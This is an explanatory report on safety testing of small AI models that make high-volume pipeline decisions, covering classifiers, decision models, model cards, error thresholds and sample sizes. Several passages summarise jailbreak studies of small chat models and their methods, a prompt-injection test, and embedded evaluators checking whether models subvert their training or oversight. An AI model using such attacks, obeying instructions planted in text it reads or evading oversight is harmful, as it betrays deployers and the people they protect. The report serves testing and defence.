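# Safety testing of small AI models that make automated decisions at high volume

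## What small pipeline models are and how they make decisions

In this report, a small AI model is a machine-learning model with up to about 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Most of those that companies build into their software have fewer than 1 billion. They filter comments, sort job applications, flag suspicious payments and route customer requests, often millions of times a day. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, usually reach the public as chat assistants or agents, and somebody reads at least part of what they write. Small models more often run in a pipeline, a chain of software steps in which the model's output automatically triggers the next step. In many pipelines, no person reviews individual decisions before they take effect. Safety testing a small model means finding out how often it is wrong, whom its errors affect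 and whether anyone would notice them.

Most small models in pipelines are classifiers. A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels, usually with a score for each label. For example, a large news site that receives 5 million comments a day might use a classifier to filter out the abusive ones. The site is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, and it may well not have trained the model itself. The developer, who trained the model, can be a company, a university group or one person who put an open-weight model online. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A careful developer also publishes a model card, which states the model's purpose, training data, test results and limits.

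### The path of one comment

Before a model scores a comment, software cleans the text by removing formatting code, converting odd characters to standard ones, and perhaps replacing web addresses with a placeholder. It then splits the text into tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input, and cuts off whatever exceeds the model's maximum length. Many models descended from BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018, accept at most 512 tokens, which is somewhat under 400 English words. An insult at the end of a very long comment may therefore never reach the model, in which case the comment gets a low score and stays up. This is a silent failure, a wrong or missing decision that produces no error message and looks like normal output.

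The model turns the tokens into a raw number for each label. With only two labels, abusive or not, one number z is enough, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a score between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 2.2 gives 0.90. A score of 0.90 means a 90% chance that the comment is abusive only if the model is well calibrated, which the formula does not guarantee. A well-calibrated model's stated probabilities match how often its answers are right, so about nine in ten comments with a score around 0.90 would be abusive.

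The software acts on a comment when its score reaches a threshold that the deployer has chosen. For example, the filter might remove comments that score 0.90 or higher, leave up those below 0.60, and queue the rest for a moderator. The software would remove a comment with a score of 0.93 within a fraction of a second and log the score. It may also send the writer a standard notice. The queue has to stay short because people review comments slowly. A moderator who spends 20 seconds on each comment gets through 1,440 in an eight-hour shift, so reviewing even 1% of the day's comments would take about 35 moderators.

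Four more terms help describe how well the filter works. Suppose it screens 1,000 comments, of which 20 are abusive. The base rate, the share of all inputs that belong to the class sought, is 2%. The filter removes 25 comments, of which 15 are abusive and 10 harmless. Its recall, the share of the cases sought that it catches, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its precision, the share of flagged inputs that deserved the flag, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it flags, is 10 out of 980, or about 1%. The same filter can look excellent or rather poor depending on which figure its seller quotes, because it leaves about 99% of harmless comments alone but 40% of its removals are wrong. A higher threshold would normally spare some of the harmless comments but let more abuse through.

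The test figures also go out of date as commenters pick up new slang, news events bring new insults, and the site rewrites its rules. Change of this kind, whether in the inputs or in the right answers, is called drift.

### The kinds of model in use

The classic comment filter is a text encoder. An encoder processes a whole text at once and converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does not generate text. To turn it into a classifier, a developer adds a small output layer for the labels and continues the training on examples that people have labelled, a step called fine-tuning. Encoders are old by the standards of the field but still widely used. Bourdois (2025), in *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, counted downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Text encoders, including their fine-tuned versions,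 made up more than 45% of the total, while decoders, the text-writing type behind chat assistants, made up 9.5%. BERT, a text encoder, accounted for 64% of the downloads of Google's models. One popular version of BERT has only 4 million parameters.

An embedding model outputs a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, and software can measure the similarity, typically as the cosine of the angle between them. A news site might store the embeddings of known spam, compute one for each new comment, and block any comment whose similarity to the spam passes a threshold. Although the model assigns no label, the threshold and the automatic action work as they do with a classifier, and the site can get them wrong in the same ways.

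Separate models handle images and audio. In Bourdois's count, vision models accounted for 21.2% of downloads and audio models for 15.1%. The heavily downloaded ones include a detector of sexual images, a model that estimates a person's age from a photo of their face, a safety checker for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and several models that separate the speakers in a recording.

A small generative model can also do a classifier's job. The deployer writes a prompt that contains the comment and the site's rules and asks whether the comment breaks them, and software extracts the answer from the model's reply. Practitioners call a model in this role a judge. If the rules change, the deployer only needs to write a new prompt, whereas an encoder would need new labelled examples and more training. However, a judge is slower because it produces its answer one token at a time, and its reply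 may not be in the format the software expects. The most downloaded generative language model in Bourdois's count was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, but the count doesn't measure how many people use it as a judge.

### Cascades

Deployers can combine a cheap model with a large one in a cascade, where the cheap model decides the clear cases and passes only the doubtful ones to the large model. In the conference talk *SafeChat*, Pereira (2026) described how DoorDash, the American delivery company, adopted a cascade to moderate messages on its platform, replacing a costly pipeline that relied on large language models alone. Fast internal models now filter out the obvious cases, and a large model scores the nuanced ones along several dimensions. The system handles millions of messages a day, and Pereira reports fewer safety incidents and shorter delays.

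Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer from a website that compares models on automated decisions, puts the cost of 1,000 decisions at between $0.023 and $1.50 across six large language models. At the highest price, using a large model to judge all 5 million comments in the comment filter example would cost $7,500 a day. If a cheap model decides 95% of them, the large model's cost falls to $375 a day.

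A cascade cannot correct a confident mistake at its first stage. If the small model labels a tenth of the abusive comments as obviously harmless, those comments never reach the large model, so the recall of the whole cascade cannot exceed 90%, however good the large model is. Someone who tests only the cases the small model was unsure about, because they seem the hardest, will miss these errors.

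### How widely people use small models

Nearly all the public evidence on how widely small models are used comes from Hugging Face, which had more than 3 million public models by December 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Bourdois examined the 50 publishers with the most downloads as of 1 October 2025, which together accounted for 80% of all downloads on the site. Among their downloads of models of known size, 92.48% were of models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, and 40.17% were of models with fewer than 100 million. Even if every model of unknown size and every model from other publishers were larger than 1 billion parameters, models below that size would still account for about 72% of the site's downloads.

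*State of Open Models in 2026* (theCUBE Research, 2026) relays a lower share from a later count, which matches Hugging Face's August 2026 report on the state of open models. Models under 1 billion parameters have 83% of all-time downloads among repositories that declare a size, and models above 100 billion have about 1%. This count and the earlier one cover different sets of publishers, so the lower share doesn't indicate a decline.

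How often a model is downloaded has little to do with how well known it is. In Bourdois's count, the seventh most downloaded model on the site was the detector of sexual images, which came from Falcons.ai, an account with about 350 followers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, notes that only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded dated from 2022, and none from 2026.

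Download counts do not measure deployments, however, because software often fetches a model again each time a server starts or an automated test runs, and each fetch can add to the count. The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or more than 7 million a day, which is far too many to all be new users. Hugging Face (2026) acknowledges in its spring report that automated systems inflate the numbers for small models, and adds that developers release far more models at small sizes, which raises the total. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) studies the adoption of about 1,500 leading open language models, and the project behind it has a measure that compares models within size classes. According to Hugging Face's spring report, the typical top-ten model of 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times the downloads of its counterpart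 above 100 billion on that measure.

The download count also understates how much small models are used. A bank can download a fraud model once, copy it to its own servers and make a billion decisions with it. DoorDash's internal models may never have been on a public site, and models that a company rents out over the internet don't appear in the download figures. The figures do show that small models are a routine part of much software. Nobody seems to have counted how many decisions these models make, or whom the decisions are about.

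### Decision models

Decision models are a new product category that offers the convenience of an LLM judge, but they answer typed questions about a text with probabilities and write nothing. TypeSafe AI, an American start-up, released the first model described this way, Jev, in September 2026. The launch post is dated 14 September, though Jevals puts the launch a day later. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, calls the category "System One models", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. The programmer Simon Willison prefers "decision models", and that name has spread. In the interface that Willison (2026) describes in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, the user sends a "state", which can be a comment, a customer record or any other text, and one or more questions about it.

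Questions come in three types. A yes/no question ("Does this comment threaten someone?") returns the probability of yes. A choice question ("Which of our rules does it break?") returns a probability for each of up to 255 options. A score question places the text on an ordered scale and returns the average level, weighted by probability. Jevals gives the example of a lukewarm restaurant review. Jev assigned probabilities of 0.69 to "mixed" (level 1) and 0.31 to "positive" (level 2), so the score was 1 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.31 = 1.31. The model evaluates all the questions in parallel, and no answer influences another.

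The advantage over a fine-tuned encoder is that the deployer does not have to train anything. The deployer describes the labels in ordinary words and can change them with the next request. Jevals still rates the fine-tuned encoder as faster and cheaper. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports that Jev accepts only text, that customers cannot fine-tune it, and that TypeSafe's own documentation rules out counting, arithmetic and comparing dates.

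Jev can only return an answer from its list, so Almeida's claim that it "can't hallucinate" is true in a narrow sense, but it can still pick the wrong answer. In one of Jevals's recorded examples, a coding agent proposes a command that would overwrite a shared copy of some code, and Jev has to choose whether to run it, ask a person or block it. Jev gave "ask" 0.50 and "block" 0.49. Software that keeps only the top answer would lose the fact that the two were nearly tied. TypeSafe advises acting on answers with high confidence, reviewing the middle band and sending the low end to a person, much as the comment filter does with its queue.

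Price is the main selling point. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free. If a comment and the question about it take 100 tokens together, filtering 5 million comments a day would cost $21. That volume requires about three times Jev's listed limit of 1,200 requests a minute, so the deployer would have to put several comments in each request or negotiate a higher limit. Almeida claims that Jev is 40 to 200 times faster than frontier models at the same level of intelligence on suitable tasks. On TypeSafe's own test, which Botmonster Tech reproduces, Jev was right in 67.8% of cases at $0.0004 each, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was right in 74.1% at $0.0836 each. Two other AI models supplied the test's reference answers, with no human labels. Jev's advantage is smaller against fast, inexpensive models. Jevals measured median response times of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds for Jev and 0.53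 to 2.21 seconds for six large language models, the cheapest of which cost slightly less per decision than Jev.

Competitors followed within a month. Microsoft built its version, Microsoft-Decision-1, by further training Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, reports that Microsoft claims the highest accuracy across 36 benchmarks and plans to move the product onto other underlying models later, so customers may eventually get a different model under the same name. In early October, OpenAI opened a trial version of its Decisions API, an interface through which other software sends requests. It has the same three question types as Jev and also accepts images (Willison, 2026, *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*). OpenAI made it generally available on 22 October (OpenAI, 2026, *Build more responsive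 apps with the Decisions API*).

| Product | Underlying model | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (TypeSafe) | not public | $0.042 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Qwen3.5-9B | $0.042 |
| Decisions API (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 |
| Kev (open copy of Jev) | Qwen 3.5, in versions of 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters | none; users run it themselves |

Box, an early customer that stores and manages documents for businesses, uses the Decisions API to classify files and route them to the next step automatically, and sends the less certain cases to reviewers. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an article on the news site Newsroom America, quotes a Box vice-president as saying that routing became about five times faster with no loss of accuracy. The evaluation behind this claim covered 30 insurance certificates, which is very few for a system meant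 to run at volume.

It is unknown whether Jev is a small model in the sense used here, because TypeSafe has not released its parameter count, its weights or a model card. Within a week of the launch, outsiders were building imitations with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Jev's low price and quick answers would fit a model of about that size, but they would also fit a larger model sold at a loss. Almeida concedes that TypeSafe cannot prove its prices are unsubsidised.

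## How much safety testing small models get compared with frontier models

When a leading laboratory releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, a report, sometimes over a hundred pages long, on the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. The card typically covers whether the model would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, whether it deceives its users, and how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Samadi (2026) argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that these documents used to be minor supplements to technical papers and are now part of how laboratories answer to the public for their models.

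### What a frontier release goes through

Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test some frontier models, and the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk. Until recently, private outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this was too late because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the finished model.

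Laboratories have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models and will publish its results. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still disagree with Anthropic publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed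 the company's early warning threshold.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or oversight. That is up to 24 person-months on one question about one company's models. Transluce's terms are tighter. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks and no payment from OpenAI. They can read models' raw reasoning, but OpenAI approves the staff, can request redactions, and does not let them publish results on models it has not released. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief executive,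 Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and that the pilot looks much more restrictive.

Not every powerful model gets this treatment. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, although *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) called such cards an industry standard. Open-weight models often get less scrutiny, even when they are large. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, and that the White House framework apparently excludes open models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

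Even the best frontier testing is of little use to a news site choosing a comment filter. The embedded assessors' published plans cover deception, subversion and the pace of AI research, but the site needs to know how many harmless comments the filter will remove.

### What small models come with

For most small models, the model card is the only public evidence of any testing. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. The site has grown since, so the proportions may have changed, but the pattern makes sense because developers already know how they trained a model, whereas finding its limits is extra work that nobody demands of someone giving a model away.

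The cards of popular classifiers vary widely. The card for Falcons.ai's detector of sexual images, the seventh most downloaded model in the 2025 count, gives an accuracy of about 98% and describes a private training set of about 80,000 images. Even at that accuracy, most of the images the detector flags can be harmless if few uploads to a site are sexual. Suppose 1% of uploads are sexual and the detector is wrong 2% of the time on both kinds of image. Out of 10,000 uploads, it would catch 98 of the 100 sexual images and also flag 198 harmless ones, so its precision would be 33%. The accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the mistakes fall mostly on swimwear, medical photographs or breastfeeding.

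Unitary is more candid in its card for Toxic-BERT, a classifier of abusive comments. It warns that the model is likely to rate comments containing swear words as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent, which could disadvantage already vulnerable minorities. The headline result is an AUC of 0.986, meaning that a randomly chosen toxic comment has a 98.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is not measured at a particular threshold, so the news site cannot use it to predict what happens if it removes everything above 0.90.

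The model card for a widely used version of DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, includes a bias test. This version classifies sentences as positive or negative. Its developers gave it the sentence "This film was filmed in COUNTRY" with different countries filled in, and the probability of "positive" was 0.89 for France and 0.08 for Afghanistan. The test takes minutes, and the result should worry anyone who uses the model to rank customer reviews from several countries. But a pipeline needs only the model's file, which software can download without anyone opening the card.

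Jev launched with less published testing than frontier models. Within a week, Botmonster Tech reported that TypeSafe had published no model card and no public benchmark scores. The first claim appears to be correct, but TypeSafe did report results from its own test of four workflows, which its staff wrote. Jev agreed with the reference answers in 76.0% of the customer service cases but only 61.8% of the invoice cases, where GPT-6 Sol reached 79.1%. In *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, paddo (2026) objects that the test measures agreement with the two other models that supplied the reference answers, rather than correctness. If both models misread a certain kind of invoice, Jev would lose points for reading it correctly.

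A later announcement shows what a customer can miss without a model card. TypeSafe AI's *Jev*, the post that introduced version 1.14, revealed that the earlier version, sold as text-only, had been able to process images all along. The company offered image input as an experimental feature, under a flag called "danger zone", and declined to vouch for it in production. That warning was fair, but a model card would normally give this sort of information at launch, together with the tests behind it.

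### Tests of small chat models

Researchers have tested a number of small models for safety, but these were mostly chat models, and the tests mostly checked whether they answer requests they should refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, tested 13 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. They first asked harmful questions directly, taken from five existing collections. Models from the Llama, Phi, MiniCPM and Qwen families mostly refused, with attack success rates around or below 10%. A few others, such as TinyLlama, did much worse. The researchers then tried five jailbreak methods, and most of the refusals proved fragile. Against a version of Qwen with 3 billion parameters, a method that appends a computer-optimised string of characters to the question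 succeeded 80% of the time, and one that hides the question inside a layered story succeeded 76% of the time. The three larger models in the comparison had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study covers no frontier model.

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested eight jailbreak methods on 63 models from 15 families, using 70 harmful questions. The models had between 100 million and 7 billion parameters. In 30 of them, the attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time on average, and 24 of the 63 answered more than half of the questions with no jailbreak at all. These results seem hard to reconcile with the 10% that Yi and colleagues found, but the 63 models include early ones, such as Dolly from 2023, that predate much of the current work on safety training. The results for individual categories need caution because the 70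 questions were spread evenly over 14 categories. Attacks on one model succeeded 80% of the time for illegal activity and 20% for hate speech, but each of those figures rests on five questions.

Studies disagree on whether small models are vulnerable because of their size or because their developers trained them badly. Wang and colleagues list size among four key factors in their abstract, but write in their introduction that it has little correlation with vulnerability. Yi and colleagues found a slight link between size and safety for direct questions and a stronger one under jailbreaks. HarmBench, a widely used set of tests from 2024, showed no effect of size within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and its developers attributed differences in vulnerability to training.

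*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on the effect of model size. It tested 12 models on the same 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the share of requests with templates that got a harmful answer fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. The Llama models showed a similar fall. The templates had much the same effect on all of them, multiplying the odds of a harmful answer by between 6 and 18. The largest Qwen model's rate with templates was lower than the smallest's mostly because its rate without them was already much lower, at 1.8% compared with 11.8%.

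Pal's results also contain the best evidence that training matters. Attacks succeeded 25.4% of the time against Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 53.8% of the time against a Llama model of nearly the same size. The rate for Mixtral, which has 47 billion parameters, was 41.0%. Pal thinks Phi's lower rate may come from how the automatic judge scored incoherent replies. But when Pal subtracts every incoherent reply from the successful attacks as a stress test, Phi's rate is still lower, at 16.2% compared with 36.4% for the Llama model.

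The two explanations are compatible. Developers tend to use similar training methods within a family, so those models differ mainly in size, while models from different families also differ in training. But Pal ran the small models in compressed form on a free cloud service and reached the large ones through commercial providers, so part of the size effect could come from compression. To settle the matter, researchers would need to train models of several sizes with the same method and run them all in the same way. For deployers, the gap between Phi and Llama is already large enough to make parameter count a poor substitute for testing the model they intend to use.

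### Why a refusal test says little about a classifier

None of these numbers applies to the comment filter. If someone sends it a request for bomb-making instructions, it can only return a score, perhaps 0.35 for "abusive". Because it can't give the instructions, its attack success rate would be zero, and so would the rate of a filter that assigned scores at random. The failures that matter are a threat that scores 0.20 and stays up, and a harmless joke that scores 0.95 and is removed. Researchers can find those only by comparing the filter's labels with the correct ones.

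A small generative model working as a judge poses an unusual problem because it can refuse to answer. Suppose the news site asks a chat model whether a vile comment breaks the rules, and the model replies that it can't help with hateful content. The software finds no label in the reply and, depending on how it was coded, may leave the comment up. A model could therefore score well on a refusal test and still perform poorly as a judge. A more relevant result from Pal's study is that, under the jailbreak templates, 31.1% of replies from the smallest Qwen model were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer, compared with 1.4% from the largest. Pal didn't ask the models to classify anything, but a model that so often responds unclearly to strange text should be checked carefully before it is used to judge such text.

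A developer can test a classifier thoroughly and still devote most of the tests to something other than classification. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models read a written policy and label content under it. At 20 and 120 billion parameters, they are too large to count as small, but they do a small model's job, and few classifiers have had so many published tests. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) contains ten tables of results, two of which concern classification. The other eight cover general knowledge in 14 languages, harmful requests, jailbreaks, obedience to instructions, invented facts and social bias. OpenAI ran nearly all of these tests on the models as chat assistants, a use it says they are not intended for. It did so because anyone can download the models and chat with them anyway, which is a sound reason.

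The two classification tables give useful but incomplete information. In OpenAI's hardest test, the models had to apply several policies at once and got every label right for 46.3% and 43.6% of the texts. On two public datasets, their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number, were between 79% and 83%. OpenAI does not give precision and recall separately, so a deployer can't work out how many harmless comments the models would flag. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than these much larger models.

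The bias results have a similar gap. They come from a question-answering test that measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question is ambiguous. A model could do well on this test and still remove more comments by one group than by another.

One of the chat results is also relevant to classifiers. In a test where a user's message tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions, the smaller model resisted only 51.2% of the time. OpenAI considers this less important for models that end users don't talk to, but anyone can put an instruction in a comment that a comment filter will read.

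### Banks as a counterexample

Banks have tested small models seriously for a long time. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. It told banks to have people who neither developed nor used a model check whether its method was sound, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what later happened. Its definition of a model was broad enough to include a credit score with a dozen variables. The scrutiny a model needed depended on how much the bank relied on it and how much harm a mistake could do.

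Lenders have an advantage over most deployers because they learn within a few years whether the borrowers their model accepted repaid. They never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid. Similarly, the news site doesn't learn whether it was right to remove a comment automatically unless a person checks a sample of the removed comments or the writer complains.

### Whether lighter testing is proportionate

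There is a reasonable case for testing small models less. A comment filter cannot design a pathogen, plan a cyberattack or copy itself to another server, so most of a system card does not apply to it. Its task is narrow, with a short list of possible answers, and its owner can usually switch it off without much disruption. Frontier-style testing would also be impractical for so many models. Spending just one working day on each of Hugging Face's 3 million models would take more than 13,000 person-years, and someone who uploads a free model with 4 million parameters probably could not host six evaluators for four months.

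Most of this is right about catastrophic risk, but it overlooks the volume of ordinary errors. A rough measure of the harm a pipeline does in a day is the number of decisions, times the share that are wrong, times the harm from each wrong one. The filter from the earlier example wrongly removed 10 comments in every 1,000. At 5 million comments a day, that would be 50,000 wrongful removals. The table compares the filter with two other pipelines, counting only mistakes against innocent people. The figures for harm per mistake are guesses, meant to show relative size.

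| Pipeline | Decisions a day | Wrongly blocked or rejected | Assumed cost of each error | Harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment filter | 5,000,000 | 50,000 (1%) | $0.05 | $2,500 |
| Card fraud check | 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | $20 | $20,000 |
| Job application screen | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | $2,000 | $200,000 |

On these figures, the comment filter makes 500 times as many mistakes as the application screen but does one-eightieth of the harm. Volume alone is therefore a bad guide to how much testing a model needs, and so is size, since the same small encoder could run all three pipelines. Over a year, the application screen would do $73 million worth of harm. This is similar to the expected harm from a frontier model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster in that year, which is $100 million.

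Frontier models warrant a kind of scrutiny that small models don't need, because they could cause disasters that allow no recovery, and nobody knows how likely those disasters are. An applicant rejected by a small model can apply elsewhere, but that doesn't justify leaving the model's error rate unmeasured.

Small models can also contribute to a catastrophe, because many of them serve as safeguards for larger ones. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its more capable safety model should examine. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small classifier that, according to The Next Web, screens text and images against rules written in plain language. If a filter like that fails to block a request for help with a biological weapon, the severity of the mistake depends on what the larger model can do.

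Narrow tasks are easier to test, which is a reason to test them. Willison notes that thousands of trial prompts cost a few cents on Jev. The main expense is producing the correct answers to check the model against. A moderator who takes 20 seconds per comment would need about 56 hours, or seven working days, to label 10,000 of them. If the test cost $20,000 in total and allowed the site to halve its wrongful removals, the benefit would exceed the cost after 16 days. However, the site would pay the $20,000, and most of the benefit would go to commenters who never knew that a model had removed their comments.

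## Setting an error limit and working out how many cases to check

Before testing a filter, a tester needs a short written record of what the filter decides, whom each kind of error harms, whether anyone can undo the harm, and how many decisions the filter makes. These facts differ between deployers, so a standard test can't supply them. NIST (2026), the US measurement standards agency, makes a similar point in a draft framework announced in August. The framework covers simple statistical models as well as language models. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it sets out a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own objectives.

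The record for the comment filter could fit on half a page. The filter removes comments that break the site's rule against abuse. Wrongly removing a comment harms its writer, while missing an abusive one harms the person it attacks and the readers who see it. The site can restore a removed comment, but by then the discussion has usually moved on, and it can't undo the effect of a threat someone has already read. The filter makes 5 million decisions a day.

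### Turning error rates into daily counts

Suppose that 1% of those comments are abusive, and that the filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. One day then looks like this:

| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmless | 24,750 | 4,925,250 | 4,950,000 |
| Total | 69,750 | 4,930,250 | 5,000,000 |

The precision is 45,000 out of 69,750, or 64.5%, so more than a third of the removals are wrong. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 99.4%, but a filter that removed nothing would reach 99.0%, because 99% of the comments are harmless.

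Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If a vendor tested the same filter on a collection in which half the comments were abusive, its precision would be 99.4%. On a day when only 0.2% of comments are abusive, it would be 26.5%. A site should therefore set its limits on recall and the false positive rate, then work out how many missed and wrongly flagged comments per day those limits would allow at its own base rate.

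### Choosing the threshold from the costs

The acceptable number of wrongful removals depends on how bad they are compared with misses. This comparison is a value judgement, so the site's editors should make it rather than its engineers. Suppose they decide that a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss. We can then set the harm of a false negative (a miss), C_FN, to 1 and the harm of a false positive (a wrongful removal), C_FP, to 4.

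Let p be the probability that a particular comment is abusive. Removing it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of leaving it up is p × C_FN. Removal is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this reasoning to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. With the editors' costs, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Equal costs would give 0.5. Suppose a bank loses $500 when it misses a fraudulent payment and $20 when it blocks an honest one. Its threshold is 20/520, or about 0.04, so the bank should block many payments that are probably honest.

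The harm from a mistake can also differ between comments. If the editors consider a missed threat as bad as 16 missed insults, the threshold for removing suspected threats falls to 4/20, or 0.2. The site can also send comments to a moderator. Suppose that a moderator's check always gives the right answer and counts as a loss of 0.2 units. For a suspected ordinary insult, removal then has the lowest expected loss when the probability that the comment is an insult is above 0.95, and leaving it up has the lowest when that probability is below 0.2. Comments in between should go to a moderator, provided the site has enough moderators.

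By the editors' standard, the filter in the table is worse than no filter. Its 24,750 wrongful removals count for 99,000 units and its misses for another 5,000, for a total of 104,000. With no filter, the site would have 50,000 misses, which count for 50,000 units. To break even at the same recall, the filter could wrongly remove at most 11,250 comments a day, a false positive rate of about 0.23%. The site can use that rate as a first error limit, but it is fairly lenient, since a filter that only breaks even isn't worth running.

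If the threshold were 0.8 and the probabilities were reliable, at least 80% of the removals would be right, but the precision is only 64.5%. Either the site has set the threshold too low or the model overstates its probabilities. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the cost formula requires calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank cases correctly.

A site that doesn't trust the probabilities can instead try many thresholds on labelled comments and keep the one with the lowest total cost. The result can differ from the formula's. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) compared the two methods for a filter of bad edits, with a miss costing 1 and a false positive costing from 1 to 50. When a false positive costs 30, the formula gives a threshold of 0.97. Above that cost, the best threshold found by testing was 1, at which the filter no longer separated vandalism from honest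 edits.

### The rule of three

A limit is useful only if the test is large enough to show whether the filter meets it. Some errors, such as removing a plea for help from someone in danger, are so serious that the site wants almost none. Suppose a tester checks n randomly chosen comments and finds no errors of this kind. If the true error rate is p, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when np is about 3, so finding no errors gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

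| Cases checked, with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors a day still possible | Labelling time at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50,000 | 1.7 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5,000 | 17 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 500 | 167 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 50 | 1,667 hours |

Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes one person about 21 working days, and a model at that limit could still make 500 errors a day. If the tester finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs roughly 47,000 cases to support the same claim. Even if the model behind Box's document routing had classified all 30 insurance certificates in its test correctly, its error rate could have been nearly 10%.

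The rule assumes that the cases are independent of each other and randomly sampled from real traffic. If a spammer posts the same message 1,000 times, those comments are closer to one case than to 1,000. A list of typical insults written by an engineer isn't a random sample of real traffic, however long it is.

The tester will find some ordinary errors, so has to estimate their rate. A random sample of 30,000 comments would contain about 29,700 harmless ones, of which the filter would remove about 149. This would put the false positive rate between roughly 0.42% and 0.58%, which is precise enough to show that the filter exceeds the limit of 0.23%. The estimate of recall would be less precise, between roughly 87% and 93%, because the sample would contain only about 300 abusive comments.

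### Sampling by score band

In a random sample, most of the comments a tester labels are obviously harmless. Out of 10,000 random comments, the filter would have removed only about 140 and missed about 10 abusive ones. A tester can do better by dividing the comments into bands by score, sampling each band separately, and multiplying the error rate in each sample by the number of comments in that band to estimate the band's total errors.

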